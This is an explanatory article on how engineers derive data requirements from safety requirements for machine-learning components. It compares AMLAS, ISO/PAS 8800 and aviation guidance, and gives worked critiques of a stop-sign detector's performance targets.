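# Deriving Data Requirements from Safety Requirements for Machine-Learning Components

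## What a data requirement is

A data requirement is a written statement of a property that a dataset, or each sample in it, must have so that developers can build an acceptably safe machine-learning model from it. Safety engineers write data requirements for components that learn from examples, such as the software that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example with a requirement that every road sign in the images be one found on UK roads. Another requirement in the example is that the box a person draws around a stop sign must enclose the whole sign, even where a branch hides part of it.

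Deriving data requirements from safety requirements is a recent practice. Engineers have long derived requirements for ordinary software from safety analyses, and industry standards describe how to test each requirement and trace it back to the hazard that prompted it. It is less clear whether data requirements can serve the same purpose. The answer depends largely on whether one treats the data as a specification of the component or as one of the products used to make it.

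### The basic terms, for a stop-sign detector

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed and hit another vehicle. Detecting a stop sign where there is none is also hazardous, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

A safety requirement specifies what a system, or some part of it, must do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. For example, Paterson and colleagues require their detector to correctly detect and locate any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. This requirement contains no reference to machine learning and could apply to a component of any design.

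A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Regulators and standards in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one. The argument holds only in the stated context. For a vehicle, engineers usually define this context with an operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The detector's ODD might be UK roads, with stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness.

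The detector is trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a video frame (more than six million numbers at 1920 × 1080 pixels in three colours) and y is its label, which gives a box around each sign and the sign's class. Developers assume that some unknown function f gives the correct label for every frame, and they look for a function h that approximates it. Training adjusts the parameters of h to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far h's outputs are from the labels. Developers want h to also work on frames that were not used in training.

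Developers therefore keep some data back. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component, calls for three datasets (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). The development team uses the development data to build the model and the internal test data to test candidate models. The verification data stay hidden from the team until it judges a model fit for release. A developer who knows the exact image on which a model fails can always find a model that gets that image right, but the wider weakness behind the failure may survive.

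### How engineers assure ordinary software

One part of the car decides how hard to brake once it knows where the stop sign is. Its safety requirement might be that the car must halt before the line. Engineers refine this into a more detailed requirement that the software shall compute the constant deceleration needed to stop the car in the remaining distance. The design then specifies a formula, a = v²/2d, where v is the speed and d the distance, and a programmer implements it in a few lines of code. At 20 metres per second with 80 metres to go, the answer is 2.5 metres per second squared, so a tester can enter those two numbers and check whether the code returns 2.5.

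Each step is linked to the next, so an auditor can trace a hazard to the lines of code and the tests that cover them, or trace any line back to the hazard. The auditor can also spot code that serves no requirement and requirements without a test.

The standards build on this pattern. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a French white paper with contributors from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway company SNCF, lists the principles that the automotive standard ISO 26262 applies to software. These are strong management and tracing of requirements, a cascade of requirement levels, tests at several levels, and version control for every element. In aviation, the worse the effect of losing a function, the higher the assurance level its developers must meet. The white paper defines a requirement as an identifiable element of a function's specification that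 people can validate and use to verify an implementation.

### What goes missing when behaviour comes from examples

The same procedure fails for the detector at the second step. Nobody can write down which patterns among six million numbers amount to a stop sign, because signs tilt, fade, collect dirt and are partly hidden by hedges. This is why developers use machine learning. Paterson and colleagues write that development typically involves "replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets", so the cascade from safety requirement to code no longer includes a detailed specification.

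Engineers can verify in the usual way that the detector's code multiplies and adds numbers correctly. But correct arithmetic is no evidence that the detector recognises signs, because the learned parameters determine what the arithmetic computes, and those came from the data. Delseny and colleagues looked for a precedent in systems that already have approval and found a partial one in the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Its behaviour also depends heavily on empirical data, so verifying the implementation is not enough, and aviation deals with this through a standard for that one function with very detailed instructions on tests. The comparison is limited because a Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a physical model of the thing it tracks, whereas an image detector has an enormous number of inputs and no such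 model.

Testing is also weaker for neural networks. With ordinary software, testers can often sort inputs into classes whose members would all reveal the same fault, then test one member of each. Delseny and colleagues report that it is not yet clear how to define such classes for neural networks, and without them a test campaign of any size covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Machine learning also changes how developers repair a component. They can trace a failed test of the braking formula to a line of code, but they can't trace a missed stop sign to a particular parameter. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model whose errors cluster in images with bright sunlight, and they suggest collecting more such images. If developers correct the component by changing its data, they have to control the data to control the component.

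Hawkins and colleagues object to letting the dataset stand in for the missing specification, so that the component should do whatever the examples show. They acknowledge the appeal of avoiding requirements that are very hard to state, but their objection concerns rare events, which include safety incidents. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a stop sign half hidden in fog. A detector that fails on every one of those frames can still be right on 99.99% of the data, and the failures will barely change a loss averaged over all the examples.

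A dataset with no foggy stop signs looks the same whether its collectors had good reason to leave fog out or never thought of it, and adding more data of the same kind would not show which. A reviewer needs a written requirement to find out. Hawkins and colleagues insist that developers still have to show that the system controls the risk of these rare events, and for that the developers need concrete requirements to build and test against.

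### Four properties of a dataset

Data requirements usually address relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. These four properties go back to a survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), which divides the life of a learned component into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. The survey sets out the properties that each stage's output needs to support a safety argument, and names these four for data. The journal version (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) kept the definitions almost unchanged, and AMLAS adopted the same four as the properties that data requirements must address.

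Relevance is how closely the data match the sensors and operating conditions of the system in use. The survey's example is a dataset of German road signs, which is not relevant to a car meant for UK roads, however good the photographs are.

Completeness is how fully the data cover the listed dimensions of variation and their combinations. A dimension of variation is a feature of the operating conditions, such as rain, divided into levels that the data must cover. If each kind of animal in a set of pictures always appears on the same background, such as cows on grass, the set is incomplete because it lacks the other combinations, and a model trained on it could learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow.

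Accuracy is how well samples and labels reflect what was really there. It covers sensor precision and human labelling errors, some of which have no obvious correction. For example, Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two careful labellers can disagree, and the model then learns from both labels.

Balance is how samples are distributed over classes and features. If a model must work for people of all ages but nearly all its data come from people between 20 and 40, the data are unbalanced in age. Balance is a property of the dataset alone, whereas completeness also depends on the world in which the system will operate. A dataset with equal numbers of stop signs and speed-limit signs is balanced over those classes, but it may still contain no pictures taken at night.

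Ashmore and colleagues write that relevance is a matter of validation and that the other properties concern verification. In software engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its written requirements, and validation means assessing whether it serves its users' real needs. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for the repeated scoring of a model during training, and AMLAS uses it for checking datasets against their requirements, which software engineers would call verification.) On this account, developers would be able to write down requirements for most of the properties and check data against them, as they do with ordinary software requirements.

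That seems too hopeful for completeness. The survey lists measuring completeness with respect to the operational domain among its open challenges, and its notion of completeness is very broad. It covers inputs the system should expect in normal use, including a fly on the camera lens, inputs that follow a failure elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens, and inputs an attacker might craft. AMLAS makes completeness checkable by tying it to a set of measurable dimensions. A reviewer can then verify that the data cover the listed dimensions, but a cracked lens counts only if someone listed it, so the hard question becomes whether the list is complete.

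### Data as specification and data as product

Delseny and colleagues suggest that in supervised learning the data "could be considered as detailed requirements" of the component's intended behaviour, which would fill the gap in the cascade. Each labelled image would then be a requirement, for example to output a box named "stop" at a given place in that frame. On its own, such an image fits their definition of a requirement fairly well. It is identifiable, a person can confirm that the label is right, and a tester can run the model on the image and compare the output with the label.

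If each example is a requirement, verification means running the model on the examples. A model that had memorised every image would satisfy every requirement but could still fail on a new road. An acceptable model would violate some of them, since the safety requirement allows misses in 5% of frames. A wrong label becomes a wrong requirement, which a well-trained model may satisfy. Tracing is also difficult, because training spreads the influence of each image over many parameters and no one can identify the part of the network that implements a particular image. Engineers would normally review each detailed requirement against the one above it, but here they would face perhaps a million of them, with no stated criterion for the review.

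AMLAS treats the dataset as a product that must itself meet requirements. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to write requirements on the data because data encode the requirements that the model will embody. ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification on the safety of artificial intelligence, also treats shortcomings in a dataset as possible causes of a violated safety requirement.

Verification then has two parts. One person checks the datasets against the data requirements, which is possible before any model exists, and another tests the model against its ML safety requirements, the measurable targets for its performance and robustness. The data requirements are few enough to read, and each can be traced to its source and to a check on the data. The rule about UK road signs, for example, comes from the ODD and is checked by searching the images for foreign signs.

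A dataset can meet every data requirement and the model trained on it can still fail its safety requirements. Data requirements therefore give weaker assurance than ordinary refinement, where a reviewer can argue that meeting the detailed requirements satisfies the requirement above them. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee a model that satisfies its safety requirements, and ask only that the data be sufficient to make such a model possible. They want a separate written justification that the data requirements are sufficient in this sense. They also want a log of the choices made in collecting and processing the data, since many different datasets could meet the same requirements.

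Treating data as a product also allows different datasets to have different specifications. If the data were simply the component's specification, it would be odd to give developers and testers different versions. Paterson and colleagues hold that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, because they should overrepresent difficult, realistic cases. The 2021 guidance, as written, is stricter and calls for a check that all three datasets meet the data requirements.

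Data requirements are useful under both views. Delseny and colleagues follow their remark about detailed requirements with a separate activity in which engineers select data and then confirm that they have the desired qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Anyone who treats a million labelled images as requirements needs criteria for reviewing them, and data requirements can supply those criteria. The views differ on what counts as a correct component. If the data are the specification, a detector that reproduces faulty labels meets its specification. Under AMLAS, the same detector fails because it must still meet the safety requirement about stop signs.

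## Published methods and what each demands

Engineers can choose among several published methods for writing data requirements. AMLAS applies to learned components in any industry, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles. For aircraft, the European regulator has proposed specifications, and an industry committee is still drafting a standard. All begin with safety requirements for the component or the system around it. They differ in how the engineer derives data requirements from them and in which documents an assessor can expect at the end.

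### AMLAS Stage 3, activity by activity

Data requirements belong to the third of AMLAS's six stages. In the first two, engineers allocate safety requirements to the component and then restate them as ML safety requirements. Some of these concern the model's performance, and others its robustness, meaning its ability to keep performing when conditions such as rain or glare vary. Stage 3 consists of Activities 6 to 9. Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for whatever the method requires and include notes and examples only as clarification.

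In Activity 6, engineers use the ML safety requirements to write data requirements for each of the four properties. They argue in a justification report that these data requirements are sufficient, and may support the argument with expert review and statistical analysis.

In Activity 7, the team generates the development, internal test and verification data, and keeps a data generation log. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into collection, preprocessing and augmentation, and the log needs entries for each. If the team films roads from an experimental version of the vehicle because the final one does not exist yet, it has to explain in the log why the differences between the two vehicles do not matter for the video. If the team uses a simulator, it should record the configuration so that someone else can reproduce the data. The simulator may also need its own approval, as software tools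 sometimes do in aviation.

Preprocessing can include filling in missing values, and studies of clinical records report that between 30% and 80% of the data may be missing. A team building a model of heart disease might estimate missing blood pressures from the patients' ages, and Hawkins and colleagues want that choice and its reasons in the log. Without the entry, a reviewer could not tell measurements from estimates. Augmentation adds samples that the team cannot gather from the real world because doing so would be too dangerous or expensive, or because the system does not exist yet. For example, if a chest X-ray classifier must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, the team can rotate each image one degree at a time and adjust the labels to match.

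Hawkins and colleagues describe an example of a difficult case for the verification data, in which a car drives on ice through fog and rain with its high beams on while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the road. Ordinary driving data are unlikely to include that scene, but it lies within the car's operating domain.

In Activity 8, the team checks the three datasets against the data requirements and records the validation results. The data need not pass every check, but the team must justify any shortfall in writing. For instance, a requirement for footage of young children stepping in front of fast cars may stay unmet, with an explanation, because nobody can collect such footage. An assessor therefore has to judge the quality of the explanations as well as the counts.

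In Activity 9, the team fills in a template for the data part of the safety case, citing the documents from the earlier activities as evidence that the data requirements are sufficient and that the datasets meet them.

Developers may repeat the activities or do them out of order. If testing shows that the model fails in some condition, they may have to return to Stage 3, change the requirements and gather more data.

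### What changed between 2021 and 2025

Paterson and colleagues, the same six people who wrote the 2021 guidance, kept the four activities and all their documents in the 2025 journal paper. They also report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The 2021 text in places refers to "Activity 4" where it means Activity 6. A team already following the 2021 guidance does not need to reorganise its work, but some definitions changed in ways that affect what it would write.

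In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues asked for balance requirements to cover the distribution of samples over classes and over features such as weather or gender. The 2025 definition of balance mainly concerns the number of samples in each class. Features of the operating conditions fall under completeness, which concerns whether each feature is present for every class. A dataset with 10,000 dry frames and three rainy ones for each type of sign could therefore satisfy a literal reading of the 2025 definitions, because every class has the same number of samples and includes rain. The 2021 wording is safer to follow here because the reviewer would also have to consider how few of the frames are rainy.

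Paterson and colleagues also narrow the source of the completeness requirements by tying them to the robustness requirements. Hawkins and colleagues allowed engineers to take the dimensions of variation from either the ML safety requirements or the description of the operating environment. If the robustness requirements don't mention snow, a team that follows the 2025 text has no prompt to ask for pictures of snow.

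The third change exempts verification data from the balance and completeness requirements, but the 2025 paper does not apply this exemption consistently. Its template for the data argument still applies to all three datasets and still contains claims that the data meet those requirements. A team can avoid the contradiction by writing separate requirements for the verification data.

### ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11

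In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which engineers usually call ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It applies only to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning.

The specification extends two older standards. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a working camera and a correctly programmed detector miss a sign in fog. Most failures caused by poor data fall under ISO 21448.

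ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. Clause 11, on data, lists activities and records, but developers have to set the thresholds themselves.

The clause follows a dataset life cycle that begins with a safety analysis of the dataset and continues with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's roughly fifteen pages, more than any other phase. Stage 3 of AMLAS has one checking activity instead of separate verification and validation phases, and it has no counterpart to maintenance.

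Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, summarises the mandatory statements of clause 11 and applies the specification to the detection of road signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the use case. By this summary, developers must:

- define a life cycle for the datasets they use to develop the AI system;
- make the life cycle iterative, so that they can respond to new safety requirements and to insufficiencies that appear after deployment;
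- cover gathering, creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance;
- identify the safety-related properties of the data and use them as inputs to the phases;
- analyse the dataset for insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to cause a violation of an AI safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that address those insufficiencies and specify measures to prevent or mitigate them;
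- ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements.

The resulting documents are a description of the life cycle, evidence from each phase, evidence of the safety analyses, and a specification of the dataset requirements.

An AI safety requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 has roughly the same role as an ML safety requirement in AMLAS. Besides tracing dataset requirements to AI safety requirements, developers must trace each refined AI safety requirement back to a safety requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. An auditor who asks why the dataset contains 3,000 pictures of signs in heavy rain should be able to follow these traces back to a missed stop sign. The traces give a reason for each dataset requirement, but they do not show that meeting it is enough.

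The specification is voluntary, like other ISO standards, so its "shall" clauses bind only companies that want to claim conformity or have promised it to a customer. Companies also have to decide which components it applies to. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) argue that a QM (quality management) rating under ISO 26262 should not exempt a learned component from further analysis. The rating means that the analysis of malfunctions assigns the component no special safety requirements.

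Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its perception software could wrongly judge a road suitable. The hazard received a QM rating because the driver remains responsible for the car, but under ISO 21448 its severity and controllability still required an assessment of the remaining risk. They assume, for the sake of discussion, that this risk is too high. The example therefore shows that the remaining risk has to be assessed, but not how often it would be too high.

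### Working forwards and backwards

In AMLAS, engineers derive data requirements from what the model must do. For example, if a detector must keep its performance over four levels of rain and four of fog, they ask for images at each viable combination of those levels. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they also consider what could be wrong with the dataset and whether each fault could lead to a violated safety requirement.

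The two directions can produce different requirements. In Hawkins's use case, the team starts with about 52,000 images from German roads and sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. If the images came from video and neighbouring frames of the same sign ended up on both sides of the split, the internal test would contain near-copies of development images, and a model that had partly memorised them would score misleadingly high. Reading a requirement about rain and fog would not reveal this fault, but someone who asks how the dataset might mislead its users could find it and then require that all images of one physical sign go into the same dataset.

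Working forwards has the advantage of giving engineers a definite list, so they can say when they have covered it. A search for possible faults has no natural end, and its results depend on the imagination of the people doing it. It is sensible to do both.

Hawkins's use case is a convenient template, but it shows only the forward direction in detail. Its data requirements encode two ML safety requirements, on performance and robustness, and use AMLAS's four criteria. Clause 11 lists evidence of dataset safety analysis among the required documents, but the example goes from the requirements to creating and checking datasets without such an analysis. Hawkins warns that the example leaves out some of the specification's requirements. A team that copies it would have to add the analysis before claiming conformity.

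AMLAS users can also discover dataset insufficiencies, since they may have to return to Stage 3 after a failed test, but by then they have already collected the data and trained a model. Clause 11 makes the search for insufficiencies part of the dataset life cycle, so it can begin before there is a model to test.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators must approve an aircraft before it enters service, so their guidance carries more weight than a voluntary specification. In NPA 2025-07, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation lasts three months, and EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules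 for each aviation domain, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The framework covers systems that learn from data, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

The AI Act adds a duty that neither AMLAS nor clause 11 states in the same form. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take particular care where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. In workshop slides on the proposed Act, EASA compared this duty with its own objectives to see what it would have to change. An engineer using AMLAS could express part of the duty as a balance requirement, but checking a finished dataset would miss the influence of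 outputs on future inputs, which occurs when the system is in operation.

EASA has published a concept paper on machine learning, now in its second issue, and funded a research project called MLEAP on the representativeness of data, guarantees that a model will generalise to new inputs, and robustness. EASA used early findings from the project in the second issue and expects the final report to support its rulemaking. The table of contents of an EASA guidance paper on machine learning also lists a step called "data and learning verification" after the verification of the inference model, the version that runs in the finished product. Developers following this order return to the data once the model exists, whereas AMLAS users check their data before they train the model.

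EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing the industry standard together, so it has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. Their joint committee dates from 2019. In August 2025, it described its seventh draft to the American regulator in the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but did not. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, showed a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

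The August 2025 slides outline the method, though the text may have changed since. Engineers first assess what would happen if each function failed. The first issue covers only functions up to development assurance level C, the middle of a scale that runs from A, for the most severe effects, to E, so a team could not use it for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The draft also excludes models that keep learning in service. Within these limits, system-level requirements guide the model's performance, the quality of the data and the development process. The objectives and documents required of developers depend on how severe a failure would be.

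In their account of what current standards lack, SAE International and EUROCAE say that engineers can trace source code to functional requirements but cannot directly trace the low-level design that a machine develops. Their draft relies on measuring performance against thresholds, with an agreed level of error.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Starting point | Data properties | Evidence | Legal standing |
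|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS Stage 3 | ML safety requirements | Relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance | Data requirements, justification report, three datasets, generation log, validation results, data argument | Voluntary guidance from a university |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | AI safety requirements and possible dataset insufficiencies | Developers must identify those that affect safety; Hawkins uses AMLAS's four | Life cycle description, evidence from each phase, dataset safety analyses, dataset requirements specification | Voluntary ISO specification |
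| ED-324 / ARP6983, as of draft 7 | System-level requirements and an assessment of functional failures | Data quality, guided by system-level requirements | Objectives and documents that depend on the severity of a failure | Unpublished industry standard in October 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Includes possible biases, under the AI Act | Compliance with specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Regulator's proposal of November 2025 |

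A car manufacturer can use ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS together. ISO/PAS 8800 defines what an assessor will look for, and AMLAS gives more help with producing it. AMLAS's data requirements can serve as the dataset requirements specification in ISO/PAS 8800, and its generation log and validation results can supply much of the evidence from the dataset lifecycle phases. The manufacturer would still have to add a maintenance plan and a dataset safety analysis, and record how the dataset requirements trace to the AI safety requirements.

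An aircraft supplier in late 2026 is in a harder position because the industry standard is not out and will not cover the most critical functions when it is. The supplier can follow the drafts, but should expect to revise its documents. AMLAS is a reasonable way to organise the evidence in the meantime, though the regulator has no obligation to accept it. It is offered as guidance only, with no responsibility accepted for losses from its use.

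In other industries, AMLAS is the natural choice because it does not assume a particular kind of product. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) also publishes safety objectives for autonomous systems and maps them to AMLAS's objectives, so a team can relate its evidence to both.

### Components without a fixed dataset

These methods fit best when developers train a model on labelled data and then freeze it. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for such offline supervised learning. Paterson and colleagues focus on conventional components, such as image classifiers, and not on generative AI such as large language models. Developers can still use generative models as tools. In Hawkins's use case, the team uses one to add glare and rain to images, then inspects a random sample of the results for relevance and accuracy.

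ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to any one AI method, but its subclause on deriving AI safety requirements for machine learning is headed "supervised machine learning", so an engineer with another kind of model will have to adapt the guidance.

Data requirements methods may need considerable adaptation for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's behaviour determines which states it encounters, so there is no finished dataset to check before training. Hawkins and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their data management guidance might also be useful for reinforcement learning.

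*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. It keeps the data requirements and the justification report but replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The training plan covers matters such as the choice of simulator, how each attempt starts and ends, and how developers will track progress. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

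The four properties still apply, but their meanings change. Where the agent learns in a simulator, accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real-world dynamics, completeness means that it covers the operating environment, and relevance means that the simulated inputs match those the deployed system will receive. Balance depends on the training plan, which should encourage the agent to explore and to revisit states where necessary. A reviewer can count the samples in each class under AMLAS, but here has to judge a simulator and a plan, and can count visits to states only after training has begun.

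Imrie and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. To meet the safety requirements, the vehicle must succeed at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In training, the vehicle, the goal and the obstacles start in random positions. In 500 random verification trials, the vehicle succeeded 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both of those requirements, and the recommendation was to return to Stage 3.

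This result supports AMLAS's rule that verification should concentrate on difficult cases, since the random trials alone would have passed the vehicle. (Even those passes are lenient, because an average below 20 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20.) The example is a weaker test of the data requirements, because Imrie and colleagues move directly to the plans without writing any requirements for the four properties. They also treat the simulator as a perfect model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which makes accuracy and relevance easy to satisfy. They plan a larger study with a physical robot, in which differences between simulation and reality would become a problem.

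They also leave open a problem with the order of the stages. Developers design the reward function in Stage 4, after the data requirements, but the reward influences which states the agent explores, and therefore whether its experience is complete and balanced. If developers change the reward to prevent collisions, the agent may stop visiting the area near the obstacle, and the developers would then have to recheck the Stage 3 properties.

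## Turning a hazard into a measurable requirement on the model

In AMLAS, engineers derive data requirements from measurable targets for the model, so a mistake in a target carries over into the dataset. The stop-sign detector is a useful test case because Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins published the same derivation in slightly different words. Both derive three safety requirements, SR1 to SR3, from the hazards of missed, falsely detected and wrongly located signs. They then restate the three as ML safety requirements, with MLR1 for performance and MLR2 for robustness. Neither source contains the numerical checks of these requirements that follow.

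### From missed signs to missed frames

Engineers first set the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting this by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers then divide it by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. If the car may miss one sign and meets 200 (both invented figures), that probability is 0.5%.

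The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, and the component that decides whether to brake receives a result for every frame. The car can therefore tolerate missing the sign in some frames. Engineers use the frame rate and the decision rule to work out how many detections per sign the car needs. They use the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road to work out how far from the sign those detections must start. The result is SR1, the requirement to detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.

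Neither source gives any intermediate figures linking the 1,000 miles to the 95%, so a reader can't check the derivation or repeat it for a different camera. The unit also changes from signs to frames.

At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera running at 10 frames per second would film each sign about 60 times, so 1,000 signs would produce 60,000 frames, and SR1 would allow 3,000 misses. If the detector misses three frames of every sign, the car will probably stop every time. But the detector could also miss all 60 frames of 50 signs, and the car would drive through 50 junctions without stopping, which is 5% of the signs and ten times the 0.5% in the invented example.

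Real misses are likely to cluster because a faded sign stays faded in all 60 frames. A team therefore has to count signs as well as frames, in both SR1 and its data. A test set of 60,000 frames may contain 1,000 different signs or only 50, and 50 signs would give little evidence about the rate of missed signs.

The timing of the misses also matters. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, as in the earlier braking example, crosses the 80 metres in 40 frames, so SR1 would tolerate 2,000 misses over 1,000 signs. These could be the first 20 frames for each of 100 signs, which would leave the car only 40 metres in which to stop, so it would have to brake twice as hard. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) illustrates the general point with a scene of four vehicles, where a detector that finds two has a recall of 50% whether it misses the nearest two or the farthest.

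### Two wordings of the limit on false detections

SR2 limits false detections. Paterson and colleagues require the detector's probability of identifying a stop sign on the planned route where none exists to be "less than 1% in each frame". Hawkins writes that where no stop sign exists at the location, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

Hawkins presumably means the same limit, so that the probability of the component reporting nothing must be above 99%. But his sentence has other natural readings. If the probability applies to "detect", the component only fails if it reports imaginary signs in more than 99% of frames, so a detector that does so in 98% would pass. An engineer who works with object detectors might also take the 99% for a confidence score, the number a detector attaches to each box. On that reading, the component could report any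 number of imaginary signs if it scored each of them at 99% or lower.

Paterson and colleagues' wording is safer, but it doesn't specify which frames the 1% refers to. Once training ends, a network always gives the same output for the same frame, so the probability of a false detection in one particular frame is either 0 or 1. The 1% must therefore be a proportion of some set of frames, and a detector could meet it on an empty motorway but not on a high street full of red advertising boards. A clearer version would be "in at least 99% of frames with no stop sign on the planned path, sampled from the ODD in the proportions of normal driving, the component shall report no stop sign".

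Even that limit may be too lenient. At 10 frames per second, an hour of driving without stop signs produces 36,000 frames, so the limit would allow 360 false detections. If these occur in isolated frames, the decision component can discard them. If they come from six advertising boards, each in view for 60 frames, the car may brake unnecessarily six times in an hour.

SR3 requires the component to locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position. Otherwise, a car on a motorway might apply a sign meant for the exit to its own lane and stop abruptly. SR3 also defines "correct location" in SR1. If the detector reports a real sign five metres from its true position, the error is a miss under SR1 and arguably a false detection under SR2, so testers need to know whether to count it once or twice.

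### Average precision as a stand-in

A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Testers compare each box with the labelled box using the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. They count the detection as correct if the IoU reaches a chosen limit, such as 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled boxes that the detector finds. If the testers accept boxes with lower confidence scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) as its mean over all classes.

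MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign. Both Hawkins and Paterson and colleagues justify this measure by noting that it incorporates recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes, so it combines a weighted assessment of SR1, SR2 and SR3 in one number. They do not show how 0.90 follows from 95%, 1% and 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues also warn that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold and that engineers must consider multiple metrics.

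A detector can pass MLR1 and fail SR1. Suppose that 1,000 frames each contain one stop sign. The detector finds 900 of the signs with no false boxes and never reports the other 100 at any confidence threshold. Precision is perfect up to a recall of 90% and zero beyond it, so the average precision is 0.90. The detector satisfies MLR1, but it misses the sign in 10% of the frames and SR1 permits only 5%.

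A detector can also meet both safety requirements and fail MLR1. Suppose the test set contains the same 1,000 frames plus 20,000 without a stop sign. A second detector finds 950 signs, all in the right place, and also reports 106 signs that aren't there, spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. It meets SR1, and it meets SR2 because it reports false signs in only about 0.5% of the sign-free frames. But its precision is about 0.9 at every level of recall up to 95%, so its average precision is about 0.86 and it fails MLR1.

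The score also depends on the mix of frames in the test set. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and raises a false detection in 1% of sign-free frames. If half of the test frames contain a stop sign, its precision is 99%. If only one frame in 200 does, which is closer to ordinary driving, the same detector's precision is 32%, and its average precision falls too. The 0.90 threshold therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the share of sign-free frames. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues then write five data requirements, none of which mentions sign-free frames.

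MLR1 is also incomplete because it gives no IoU limit. The review of probabilistic detection describes a common variant that averages the score over limits from 0.5 to 0.95, and *USC* (2022) refers to surveys that found more than ten variants of the calculation. The word "mean" is also ambiguous. MLR1 names only the stop sign, so there should be nothing to average over, but a tester might run standard software on all 43 classes in Hawkins's dataset. If the other 42 classes each scored 0.92, the mean would reach 0.90 even with a stop-sign score of 0.06.

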